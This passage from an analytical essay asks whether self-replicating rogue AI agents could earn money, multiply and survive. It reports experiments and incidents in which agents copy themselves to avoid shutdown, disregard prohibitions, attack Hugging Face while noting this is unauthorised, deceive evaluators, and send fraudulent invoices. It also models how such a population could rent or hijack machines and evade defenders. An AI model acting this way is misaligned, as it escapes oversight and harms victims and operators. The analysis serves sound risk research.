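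The longer an agent's goal takes to reach, the more a spare copy of itself would help. If an agent has a 1% chance of being shut down on any given day, it will finish a one-day task 99% of the time, so a copy would hardly help. It has only about one chance in 40 of finishing a project that takes a year, and a copy could save that project. Developers are training agents to work for longer and to give up less easily. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack for persistence, among other things.

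The argument that an agent would copy itself to avoid shutdown fails if the agent doesn't care what happens after its present task, or if its goals include accepting the decisions of the people in charge. The attempt may also attract attention and bring on the shutdown, and a copy is useful only if it pursues the same goal. If the developer would give the work to another model, the agent's survival may add nothing. The argument therefore applies only to a certain kind of agent, and it doesn't show whether developers are building that kind.

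The idea that agents would copy themselves to avoid shutdown would be weakened if agents made no attempt even when they had long-term goals, knew shutdown was coming, could copy themselves, and believed the situation was real. It would be supported if agents copied themselves more often under threat of shutdown, even though copying didn't help with their assigned task. In a 2024 experiment by Meinke and colleagues, which Air and colleagues cite, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. That result comes fairly close to the supporting evidence described here.

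*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on the tendency to replicate. Zhang and colleagues put 21 models in charge of a simulated online service and did not mention replication in the instructions. In one scenario, too many requests were arriving, and the agent had to reduce the load to a healthy level. In the other, an automatic process was removing copies of the service to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. Each model attempted each scenario ten times. Over half the models showed what Zhang and colleagues call a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

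"Uncontrolled" here means making more copies than the task required. Some copying was expected, because a busy service needs more copies of itself and a human engineer would also have added them. Under heavy load, Claude Sonnet 4 made an average of two copies per attempt and never exceeded the requirement, while Qwen2.5-72B averaged between six and seven and exceeded it every time. When the automatic process was removing copies, Sonnet 4 made too many in 90% of its attempts, and in 40% of its attempts it set up a separate installation that the process could not reach. Zhang and colleagues call this an escape, but the installation remained on the same cluster, and they had defined success at the task as setting one up.

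The commercial models in the study ran on their developers' servers, outside the cluster, so their agents could not have copied any weights. The experiment shows that many models use resources carelessly and will make copies of a service when told to keep it running. This behavior could matter in a company that gives agents broad permissions. The experiment is weak evidence that models value their own survival, because they were told to keep the service online.

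A further test came closer to separating the two. Zhang and colleagues told four of the models, in the scenario with too many requests, that they were not permitted to use the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then made copies in two attempts out of ten, down from nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped altogether. When the researchers added that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced, o4-mini made copies in three attempts, and the other models did so as often as before. One additional attempt out of ten could easily be chance, though Zhang and colleagues interpret o4-mini's result as a worrying disregard for constraints when self-preservation is at stake. Claude Sonnet 4 went on making copies in every attempt despite the prohibition, according to their results, although they write that the Claude models obeyed it completely.

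The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence against the idea that agents will try to preserve themselves. METR found that agents often volunteered for experiments that risked wrecking their own task to gain information for the group, and several crashed or ended their own runs as a result. Coordinators sought out agents that had little working time left. This is consistent with the argument about long-term goals, which predicts that an agent will protect itself only as a means of protecting its goal. But it suggests that a group of agents could be dangerous and persistent even if none of its members tried to survive.

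### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Several critics object to describing the events of 2026 as agents going rogue. Glyn Moody calls the phrase an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and hides the real issues, in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Techdirt, 2026). Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that the agents did what they had been trained to do, in sandboxes with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who works at the security company SentinelOne and sits on an OpenAI advisory council, described the Hugging Face attack as negligence. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said Anthropic's agents were simply following human instructions.

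OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate and persist, and it gave its agents exercises that may have had no solution. In late May, an internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the security alarm in early July did not understand what the messages meant. Anthropic's models had been told to attack a simulated target, but nobody had made sure that the target was simulated.

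It is harder to argue in the other cases that the agents only followed instructions. Nobody told the agents in AISI's test to deceive anyone. A faulty prompt had led some of them to believe the exercise had no permitted solution, but others overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. Several of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and then carried on. Others saw the same message board and refused to take part, so the assignment alone did not determine what an agent did.

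OpenAI disagrees with the critics and calls the incident a "warning shot", because agents worked around technical controls and took dangerous actions that no human had directed. AISI likewise observes that deception in pursuit of a goal had been largely theoretical until recently. For years, people worried about AI had predicted that a system with a harmless assignment would seek access and resources simply because they are useful. Some of OpenAI's agents did this when they stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group. Their behavior, which involved no hatred, rebellion or wish to be free, confirms an important part of the old warnings.

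The critics mainly dispute who is to blame, but agents can be dangerous even if the company running them was negligent. Better sandboxes and closer monitoring would probably have prevented most of these incidents, but they would not stop someone from downloading a model and releasing it on purpose, which remains the easiest way for a replicating agent to get loose.

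## How rogue agents could earn money and multiply

Whoever releases a replicating agent supplies a machine for the first copy, but every later copy needs another machine with a suitable chip. A rogue population could rent machines with money it earns, but then it has to make a profit. It could also break into machines that other people pay for, but then it has to take new machines faster than their owners take them back.

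### Lawful online work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of the projects. Less than a year later Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

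Whether an agent could support itself this way depends on how much projects pay and how much the agent costs to run. The median project paid $200 and took a person about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI, which helped build the index. The technology news site The Decoder puts the value of all 240 projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. If Fable 5 succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects, and clients paid only for acceptable work, it would earn about $95 per attempt. The testers let it spend up to $150 on each. Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, with a success rate of 8.3% and a limit of $50, would earn about $50 per attempt. Agents don't always spend up to the limit, so on these figures the best models are near breaking even.

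But the index leaves out much of what a freelancer does. The agent receives a complete brief and never has to find a client, win the job or collect the money. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in several tests of this kind are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean an agent could do a whole job. Some agents also cheat. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom and delivered it with a crude 3D model that didn't match, work that a client who opened both files would probably reject.

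In late November 2026, Andon Labs had three leading models start five online businesses each, with $1,000 of real money per business and no human help. All 15 lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports a total of 12 sales, $825.91 in revenue and $2,742 in losses, before the cost of running the models.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mainly of energy reports for building permits and printed programmes for funerals. Its five businesses took in about $44 a day each but spent so much on advertising that each lost about $63 a day. According to Andon Labs, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. It sold nothing and lost the least, an average of $89 per business over the whole test.

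Even so, Andon Labs concluded that the models are getting close to running a profitable business, and the figures partly support this. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4% and the same average sale, the same advertising would have brought in about $1,640, against spending of about $1,710. Three days is also a short time for a new business, and the rules prohibited unsolicited messages.

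An earlier test with looser rules had worse results. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer, a bank account and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Their only revenue in 72 hours was $5 that one agent paid itself. Almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours straight. Running the models cost about $2,800, or $133 per agent per day. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent that took over a working phone app for 24 hours, gained five users and lost $447.

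Longer experiments have gone no better. An AI-managed shop in San Francisco had lost $13,000 by April, according to The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). A café in Stockholm took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent over $16,000, partly because the agent forgot what it had already ordered, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). Shops and cafés need premises and staff, which a rogue agent would struggle to get. Internet radio needs neither, but four AI-run stations together made only a few hundred dollars in about six months, or less than a dollar a day each, according to Barrett Media (2026).

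One agent may have done better. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. The earnings figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder. Qu and colleagues concede that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long, but they argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, or only some of the time. The argument is stronger for a population than for a single agent. If one copy in a hundred found a profitable trade, it could tell the others, so the best result in these experiments may matter more than the average, though the best so far is a small loss.

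### Fraud and other crime

A fraudster doesn't have to deliver anything, so crime could be profitable for an agent whose honest work isn't good enough to sell. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise its revenue may drift into crime for this reason, even if its makers never intended it to.

Two agents in the Bottleneck Labs test did drift that way. After email providers had limited or blocked its messages, an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent 50 strangers invoices totaling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. The agent considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was a legitimate way to sell. An agent built on xAI's Grok 4.5 sent another $81 in invoices, and messaged job seekers so much that one complained in public. The researchers cancelled the invoices as soon as they saw complaints, so the test doesn't show whether anyone would have paid. The Qwen agent's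 invoices averaged $247, enough to rent a suitable AI chip for almost a week.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's safeguards, and quotes a security analyst who says that criminals can use the model to write phishing emails and fraud scripts. Another analyst told Axios that few criminals yet have the skill to use AI on a much larger scale. This shortage matters less for rogue agents, because they would not need a criminal to operate them. But they would need the skill themselves, and none of these reports measures what an agent can steal without a human partner.

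The total that criminals take online is unlikely to limit a small population of rogue agents. At $36 a day per chip, $1 billion in stolen money would rent about 76,000 chips for a year. It is much harder to estimate how much one copy could steal and keep before someone stops it. Victims' losses also overstate a thief's income, because banks reverse some payments and helpers take a share.

### A population that rents

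Suppose that each copy earns *r* dollars a day after advertising and other business expenses, and pays *c* dollars a day for its computer. It saves what is left until it can pay *k* dollars to set up a new copy. Meanwhile defenders shut down a share *d* of the copies each day. The population then grows at a daily rate of

growth = (r − c)/k − d.

The fraction is the number of new copies that each copy can pay for in a day.

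Air and colleagues put the market price of renting an A100, an older Nvidia chip with enough memory to run Qwen3.6-27B, at $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour, the daily rent for each copy, *c*, is $36. The other numbers in this example are invented: each copy earns $60 a day, a new copy costs $240 to set up, and defenders shut down 5% of copies a day. Each copy then saves $24 a day, enough for a tenth of a new copy, so the population grows by 10% − 5% = 5% a day and doubles in about 14 days.

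If each copy earns $40 a day instead, it saves only $4 after rent. The population then gains 1.7% a day and loses 5%, so it halves about every three weeks. It dies out even though each copy makes a profit, because the profit is too small to replace the copies that defenders shut down. To hold its size in this example, the population needs to earn $48 a day per copy, with $36 going to rent and $12 to replacements.

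Qu and colleagues distinguish two conditions. An agent supports itself if its expected revenue covers its costs, and its lineage survives if new copies start faster than defenders remove old ones. The formula links the two conditions because surplus revenue pays for new copies.

Growth depends heavily on the price of renting chips. With earnings of $60, the population grows by 10% a day if an A100 costs $1 an hour, and doesn't grow at all if it costs $2. Growth depends just as much on the set-up cost of $240. Copying takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to Air and colleagues, so chip time accounts for at most $2 of that. The rest is an allowance for deposits, new accounts and failed attempts, and nobody has measured what those would cost a rogue agent.

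The growth in this example can't continue for long. At 5% a day, ten copies would become a million in under eight months, and together they would have to earn about $22 billion a year to keep making $60 a day each. Their income would fall long before that, as they competed with one another and with everyone else's AI.

The experiments do not support earnings of $48 a day, let alone $60. Fable 5.2's businesses lost $63 a day even before the cost of the model. They also ran on a closed model, whereas a copy on a $36 chip has to use a much smaller open-weight model, which would probably earn less. But one chip can process several conversations at once, so a single copy could run several small businesses or frauds in parallel. The earnings of such a copy are the most important unknown in the renting model.

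### Accounts, identity checks and moving money

The researchers opened bank accounts for the agents in these experiments, gave them debit cards and registered them with Stripe, which processes card payments. A rogue agent would have to get all this for itself, and banks and payment companies check their customers' identities.

Agents already have trouble with much simpler checks. In the Andon Labs test, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. Fable 5.2 would not enter a false date of birth on a form. Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up, and it completed tasks that the other models passed to a human. The trouble is therefore partly that models refuse, and someone who releases an agent on purpose can choose a model that refuses less. But lying on a form is much easier than passing a check that requires a document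 and a live face.

An agent could avoid some of these checks by using cryptocurrency. Anyone who holds the secret number, or key, for a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it. The owner doesn't need a bank's approval, and no company can close the wallet. Qu and colleagues point out that some firms selling computing power or access to language models accept cryptocurrency, so an agent could in principle pay for these services without a bank account.

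A wallet lets an agent store and move money, but the agent still needs a way to earn it. Agents could trade cryptocurrency, with the usual risk of losing money. Some agents, such as the chatbot Truth Terminal, already have their own wallets, but Qu and colleagues say that most of these agents depend on a single source of income, typically the sale of joke cryptocurrencies known as meme coins. They can lose that income if one platform changes its rules.

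Most customers, and many victims of fraud, pay by card or bank transfer. To turn these payments into cryptocurrency, an agent has to use an exchange, and many countries require exchanges to identify their customers. The agent could use stolen identities or pay people to open accounts. Qu and colleagues note that agents can already hire humans through websites. But every helper has to be paid, and can steal from the agent or report it.

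In the renting model, this friction could stop the population from growing without anyone having to find a copy that is already running. If payment companies froze or refunded a third of each copy's takings, earnings of $60 would fall to $40, and the growing population in the example would shrink. If rental firms closed half of all new accounts before the copies there could start work, and kept the deposits, the cost of each successful copy would double to $480 and growth would stop.

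### A population that steals

An agent running on a hijacked computer needs no customers, bank account or hosting provider. Guan and colleagues, who built the Toronto worm, emphasise that each new infection costs the attacker nothing. Criminals have similarly profited from other people's computers for years through "cryptojacking", which means using them to mine cryptocurrency without permission.

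For this way of life, the reproduction number is

suitable machines found per day × success rate × days survived.

A machine is suitable if it is reachable and vulnerable and has a chip that can run the model. If each copy lasts 10 days and successfully copies itself to 33% of the suitable machines it finds, a copy that finds one a day leaves 3.3 successors. The population would then gain 33% a day and lose 10%, so it would double in about three days. The reproduction number stays above one, and the population keeps growing, as long as each copy finds more than about one suitable machine every three days.

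That threshold may be harder to reach than it looks, because the 33% comes from the Palisade tests, whose targets were deliberately weak. It also counts any copy that answers requests, even one that never tries to copy itself again. In a stricter version of the test, the agent also had to start the copy on its next attack. The two Qwen models that Air and colleagues tested this way succeeded in only 3 of 48 runs. At that rate, a population would need about 1.6 suitable machines per copy per day. Newer open-weight models are much better at breaking in, so the present rate against weak targets is probably higher, but real servers are harder to break into.

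The 10 days come from a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, which Air and colleagues cite for the median time organisations take to detect an ordinary intruder. Owners may notice a language model sooner because it keeps an expensive chip busy, but they don't always remove an intruder as soon as they detect it. The formula also requires the mean lifetime, which is longer than the median if a few copies survive for months.

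| Input | Value in the examples | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per copy per day | $60 or $40 | Guess; agents in real businesses have lost money |
| Rent per copy per day | $36 | Market price; the range is $24 to $48 |
| Cost of setting up a copy | $240 | Guess |
| Share of rented copies shut down per day | 5% | Guess |
| Success rate against a suitable machine | 33% | Measured, but on weak targets |
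| Days survived on a stolen machine | 10 | Measured for ordinary intruders, not for AI agents |
| Suitable machines found per copy per day | 0.3 | The number needed to break even; the real one is unknown |

The number of suitable machines also limits the population, because each copy finds fewer free machines as more are occupied. Suppose the world has 10,000 such machines, and a copy would find one a day if all of them were free. If owners remove the copies but leave the weaknesses in place, the population levels off at about 7,000, where each copy makes an average of one new copy before it is removed. If owners also repair the weaknesses, the supply of machines shrinks and the population eventually dies out, unless agents keep finding new weaknesses.

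The Toronto worm's spread slowed in a network of only 33 machines. At the pace of its first five days, it would have taken over the whole network in about 30 more hours, but after seven days it held only 20 machines on average. The rest were probably just harder to break into.

Agents can also combine renting and stealing. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) lists several ways for agents to multiply, including the use of stolen keys to other people's accounts with AI companies. An agent with a stolen key or cloud login can use rented machines at the account owner's expense until the owner sees the bill. It doesn't have to find a badly protected server with the right chip, because the cloud company has plenty. This may be the easiest way for a small population to keep running, although it depends on companies that can close the account.

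### Strength in numbers

Both formulas assume that a copy is as productive in a large population as in a small one. Crawley and Tanaka ask what happens if agents become better at breaking into computers when more of them work together. In their model, the whole population makes a joint attempt to get more computers, and the chance of success, *p*, rises with the number of agents. A success adds κ new agents for every existing one, and a share μ of the agents disappears during each attempt. The expected growth per attempt is

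κ × p − μ.

In a hypothetical example, each success adds one new agent for every two existing ones (κ = 0.5), and 10% of agents disappear during each attempt. The population then needs a 20% chance of success to hold its size. Ten agents with a 10% chance would shrink by 5% per attempt on average, while a thousand of the same agents with a 40% chance would grow by 10%. The critical size is somewhere between ten and a thousand agents, and above it the population grows even if individual agents don't improve. Biologists call this a strong Allee effect, after the ecologist Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

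If AI agents behave like this, a small group could die out in a test even though a larger group would grow. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend testing gradually larger groups in controlled environments. The Hugging Face attack and the Toronto worm have already shown that agents can help one another. It is much less clear how quickly the chance of success rises with the number of agents, and Crawley and Tanaka say their model is not meant to make precise predictions.

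The model also makes the generous assumption that the number of machines gained from a success is proportional to the population, so a thousand agents gain a hundred times as many as ten. This could be true if the agents discover a flaw in software that runs on a huge number of computers. It is less plausible if every company has different defences and each success opens up only one network. If a success always brought 100 machines, however many agents took part, and losses were 10% per attempt, the population could not grow beyond 1,000 even if every attempt succeeded. Crawley and Tanaka also leave out the scarcity of machines and the greater attention that a large population would attract, both of which would slow its growth just as cooperation began to help.

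## Whether legitimate AI would outcompete them

Rogue agents would have to compete with legitimate AI for work and computers. Companies already sell the work of AI agents, rent the chips rogue agents would need, and can add copies whenever another copy would pay for itself. If these companies can do every profitable job more cheaply, rogue agents will never earn the surplus they need to multiply.

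### The argument from competition

Lawful companies start with large advantages over rogue agents. They can use the best closed models, whereas a rogue agent will usually have to use an open-weight one. They rent chips in bulk and have enough customers to keep those chips in use. They can also sue a client who doesn't pay and build a reputation under one name. A rogue agent would be easier to find if it kept the same name for years, but it would lose its reviews each time it changed names.

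The essay *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* lists similar handicaps for a business built on a runaway model: customers stay with brands they know, courts act against pirated software, and people distrust a rogue AI. But it mainly argues that a runaway model could sell its own very valuable weights to a competitor of its developer. This could earn a stolen or escaped closed model a lot of money, but it doesn't help an agent built on an open-weight model, because nobody will pay for a file that anyone can download.

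The handicaps matter more as competition pushes the price of AI work towards its cost. Suppose a copy earns $60 a day on a chip that rents for $36 a day. Any company can make $24 a day by renting another chip, so companies rent more. The extra copies increase the supply of AI work, which lowers its price, and the extra demand for chips raises their rent, until little profit is left.

In an invented example of how the competition might end, a lawful copy earns $42 a day and pays $40 in rent. A rogue copy pays $50, because it has to use sellers who ask few questions and it loses a deposit whenever one of them evicts it. It earns $35, because clients pay less to a stranger who offers no contract. The lawful copy makes $2 a day and the rogue copy loses $15, so the rogue population shrinks even if nobody tries to shut it down.

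A rogue agent running on an open-weight model would find it especially hard to compete, because any hosting company can lawfully sell the same model's work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much. Customers have little reason to pay a rogue agent more than a lawful host charges for the same model.

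Real markets take time to reach this state, and AI changes so fast that there will always be new, temporarily profitable niches. A rogue agent could support itself in one, but it would then have to stay hidden and keep finding new ones before lawful companies did.

In the discussion of the LessWrong post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, one participant replied that a replicating agent doesn't have to beat its competitors as long as it can pay for itself. That is true, but if the agent earns money by working, its competitors largely determine whether it can cover its costs, because they set how much it can charge and how much it pays to rent a computer.

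### Share and number

"Outcompete" can mean that rogue agents die out or only that lawful AI grows faster. Suppose there are a million lawful copies and 10,000 rogue ones, and each year the lawful copies triple while the rogue ones double. After three years there are 27 million lawful copies and 80,000 rogue ones. The number of rogue agents has fallen from 1% of the number of lawful copies to about 0.3%, but it has grown eightfold.

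The ratio of rogue to legitimate AI matters if the danger is that rogue agents will outbid everyone else for chips, dominate the economy or overpower defenders who have AI of their own. For fraud, the number of rogue copies matters more, since 80,000 copies can write to eight times as many victims as 10,000 can. Better protection might offset this, but total harm would fall only if each copy did less than an eighth as much damage as before.

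The problem can therefore grow even as the ratio falls. Competition would eliminate it only if rogue agents couldn't cover their costs at all, which is much harder to show outside the market for lawful work.

### Crime, stolen computers and free upgrades

No legitimate company sells fake invoices or ransomware attacks, so a rogue agent that lives by crime doesn't have to compete with legitimate companies on price. The security blog *Root Cause* argues that crime pays far more than an agent's other sources of income, and that the prospect of arrest won't deter agents as it deters people: "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." That last claim goes too far, because police can seize the money and machines an agent needs to keep running, even though they can't imprison it.

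Rogue agents would still compete with human criminals, who can download the same models and go after the same victims, and who already have accomplices and bank accounts. As fraud increases, people and banks become more suspicious and each fraudster earns less.

Rogue agents' only advantage over human criminals is that they don't need to be compensated for the risk of prison. A criminal might want at least $400 a day for taking that risk. If the criminal runs ten copies of an agent, each must make a profit of $40 a day, so competition among such criminals would leave a rogue agent able to make about $40 a day too. With a thousand copies, each needs to make only 40 cents, which leaves a rogue agent almost no profit. The agents' advantage therefore shrinks as human criminals automate more.

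An agent that steals computers doesn't pay rent for them, so competition that raises rents doesn't directly affect it. But criminals want the same machines to mine cryptocurrency or run their own agents, and the next one to break in may remove the agent. High rents could also hurt it indirectly, because the owner of an expensive chip has more reason to check who is using it.

Rogue agents also don't have to fall further and further behind, because they can download each new open-weight model for free. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, is an example of how much one upgrade might add. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model used about $1,000 of computing to build a working attack on Firefox from fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

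However, a rogue agent that upgrades to new weights is then running a different model, which may refuse to continue what the old one was doing. Only the harness, notes and instructions carry over, and the new model may be too large for the old hardware.

Defenders also get better AI models, usually before attackers do. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could also build sophisticated attacks by itself, only to trusted defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. That head start helps only if someone fixes the flaws and users install the fixes in time. The Firefox attack worked after the flaws had been fixed but before users had installed the fixes.

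### Lawful agents under lax management

If lawful AI wins the competition, it matters how well its owners control it. In the same LessWrong discussion, another participant described how an ordinary company could arrive at self-replicating agents step by step. The company sells AI services profitably and rents more and more computers. It lets its agents learn from their own results to earn more. Since setting up new copies is tedious, it lets the agents rent the machines and start the copies themselves. People can still shut down a copy that malfunctions, but nobody approves each new copy.

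Such companies would take most of the profits that could otherwise sustain rogue agents, and would do so sooner because their agents don't need to be fully autonomous. The participant found this less alarming because the agents remain under a company's legal authority, but also more alarming because the company never crosses an obvious line at which someone would stop it. According to another comment on *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, while rogue agents struggle to survive, people will be deliberately using millions of models that may have harmful aims of their own, some of them for sensitive work such as building better AI.

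The events of 2026 fit this view better than they fit the idea of a population of rogue agents operating independently. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's account, in OpenAI's own tests. Lax management is also easier to correct, because a company has a known location, a budget and assets it could lose in court. But the argument offers little reassurance about AI in general, because it shifts the concern from a small population that everyone wants to remove to a very large one that its owners want to keep.

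Customers would normally be expected to discipline the owners by refusing to pay for AI that serves them badly. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) examine whether that would be enough. In their model, AI controls machines that can produce either consumer goods or more machines, and each new machine runs the same program as the one that made it. Small errors occasionally create a program that puts slightly more of its output into new machines than it should.

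If buyers can see exactly what each program does, they pay less for machines that favour their own multiplication, and those machines disappear. But machines with this fault always spread if buyers see only an imperfect signal of performance, because smaller faults are harder to detect, and the penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage. Loosely, a fault one tenth the size might bring one tenth of the advantage but only one hundredth of the penalty. Small faults then accumulate until machines produce only more machines and people consume nothing.

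The result holds for any imperfect signal, however accurate. But Ely and Szentes consider only market forces. A real developer can replace every copy of a faulty model with a new version, and governments can intervene long before consumption falls to zero. Their model is a reason to doubt that competition alone keeps lawful AI useful, but it doesn't indicate how quickly lawful AI would stop being useful.

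### Whether natural selection favours AI that spreads

Ely and Szentes borrow their reasoning from biology. The best-known version of this argument is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Natural selection acts on anything that competes and varies, and species that behave selfishly towards other species usually do better than altruistic ones. Hendrycks infers that the most successful AI agents will probably be those that pursue their own interests with little regard for people. If so, rogue agents that start out as poor competitors could improve, and lawful agents could become more like them.

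The philosophers Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* that this overlooks the role of people, who select AI systems for obedience and helpfulness much as they breed dogs. Even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish AI if buyers don't want it. Boudry and Friederich accept, though, that AI could become a grave danger if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

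Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They think the second kind is uncomfortably close, partly because nobody centrally controls open-weight models, which users, hobbyists and competitors copy and modify. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs, and their differing tastes produced many kinds of dog rather than one dangerous kind.

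Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about whether greater intelligence makes AI harder to control. They argue that cattle breeders never had to worry about their animals outwitting them, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which could make it uncontrollable. Boudry points to chess programs, which became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak for agents, since a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with a computer and an internet connection has many more ways to get around its instructions.

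Both sides agree that selection would operate in a rogue population, and it could work quickly. Suppose there are 1,000 rogue copies, ten of which have a harness that hides them well. Every copy makes a new one every ten days on average. Defenders remove 20% of the ordinary copies each day, but only 5% of the well-hidden ones. The ordinary copies then decline by 10% a day, while the hidden ones grow by 5%. After 30 days about 85 copies are left, half of them well hidden. After 95 days there are more than 1,000 again, nearly all well hidden.

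In this example no copy ever changes what it does. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses the same assumption in its model of Darwinian evolution, where each lineage keeps its behaviour and only its share of the population changes. Müller and colleagues compare the effect to antibiotic resistance, because any control that doesn't remove every copy favours the copies that can get round it. Boudry agrees and expects feral AI to be very hard to eradicate.

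However, selection can only favour traits that some copies already have. Boudry thinks a drive for dominance or self-preservation would take thousands of generations of blind selection to develop, unless someone programs it in. At one generation every ten days, a thousand generations would take 27 years. This estimate is reassuring only if the variation is blind. Agents that rewrite their own harness or switch to a better model could change much faster, and they could be good at surviving without having a drive to survive.

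*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) supports the critics on lawful AI, noting that people will at first decide which systems receive computing power and therefore which lineages grow. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry stress that this could change quickly. They point out that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, and that breeders who can judge a complex system only by its behaviour may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this carries some risk and supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

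In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) complain that nobody has said how to measure when a system has passed from breeding to uncontrolled evolution. Without such a measure, Boudry and Müller's group can look at the same experiments and disagree about how near the danger is.

Selection could make rogue agents better at hiding and spreading without giving them a model as good as the best lawful ones, and Boudry's competition argument relies on this. Parasites and predators rarely wipe out the species they live on, but early humans hunted several large mammals to extinction. Boudry answers that those mammals had no intelligent allies, whereas rogue AI would have to compete with lawful AI. How much protection this offers depends on how much better the lawful AI is.

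### The gap between open-weight and frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and most of them are closed. Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones as the time since a closed model first matched today's best open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and the research group Epoch AI both compare models on indexes that combine many tests, while Mozilla looked at how long a task an agent can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, considers only hacking. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from those with secret questions.

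| Comparison | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Overall score, best American open-weight model | Raschka | 177 days |
| Overall score, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Tests with public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
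| Tests with secret questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

The larger gaps are probably more relevant to rogue agents. Hacking is one of the skills they would need most, and secret questions better show how a model handles unfamiliar situations because no developer can have trained a model on them. Raschka also counts only models that the public can use, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

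A rogue agent may not be able to run the best open-weight model. Raschka's catalogue lists Amazon Ergo, the leading American model, at 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights alone would need 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An agent that has captured a single chip must use a much smaller model, so it is further behind than the table suggests.

The difference in ability that a gap in months represents also depends on how fast models are improving. Mozilla calculates that its 4.4-month gap lets closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long, given that the length they can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If that length doubled every three months, the same gap would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long.

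People who expect lawful AI to contain rogue agents must assume that frontier models will stay ahead of open-weight ones and that defenders and companies will use the better models. Those who expect rogue agents to survive must assume instead that survival takes a fixed level of skill. If it does, open-weight models will reach that level a few months after frontier models do, as long as developers keep releasing weights, so the frontier's lead only delays the problem.

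The first assumption suits paid work, where customers compare an agent with the alternatives available at the time. The second is more accurate for breaking into neglected computers. A server that nobody has updated for years doesn't become harder to break into when a better model comes out, unless somebody uses that model to protect it.

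## Whether they could be detected and shut down

Old, neglected machines are easy to break into, but anyone who checks one can easily spot a language model running on it. Whether rogue agents could grow into a lasting population therefore depends partly on who can notice a copy, how soon they do, and whether they can switch it off.

### The traces a copy leaves

A replicating agent has to do several things, each visible to different organisations. It searches networks for machines and then transfers its weights, which are very large. Those of Qwen3.5-122B, one of the models that copied themselves in the Palisade tests, take up about 119 gigabytes. The copy keeps an expensive chip busy for as long as it works, and if it rents the chip, it has to pay someone.

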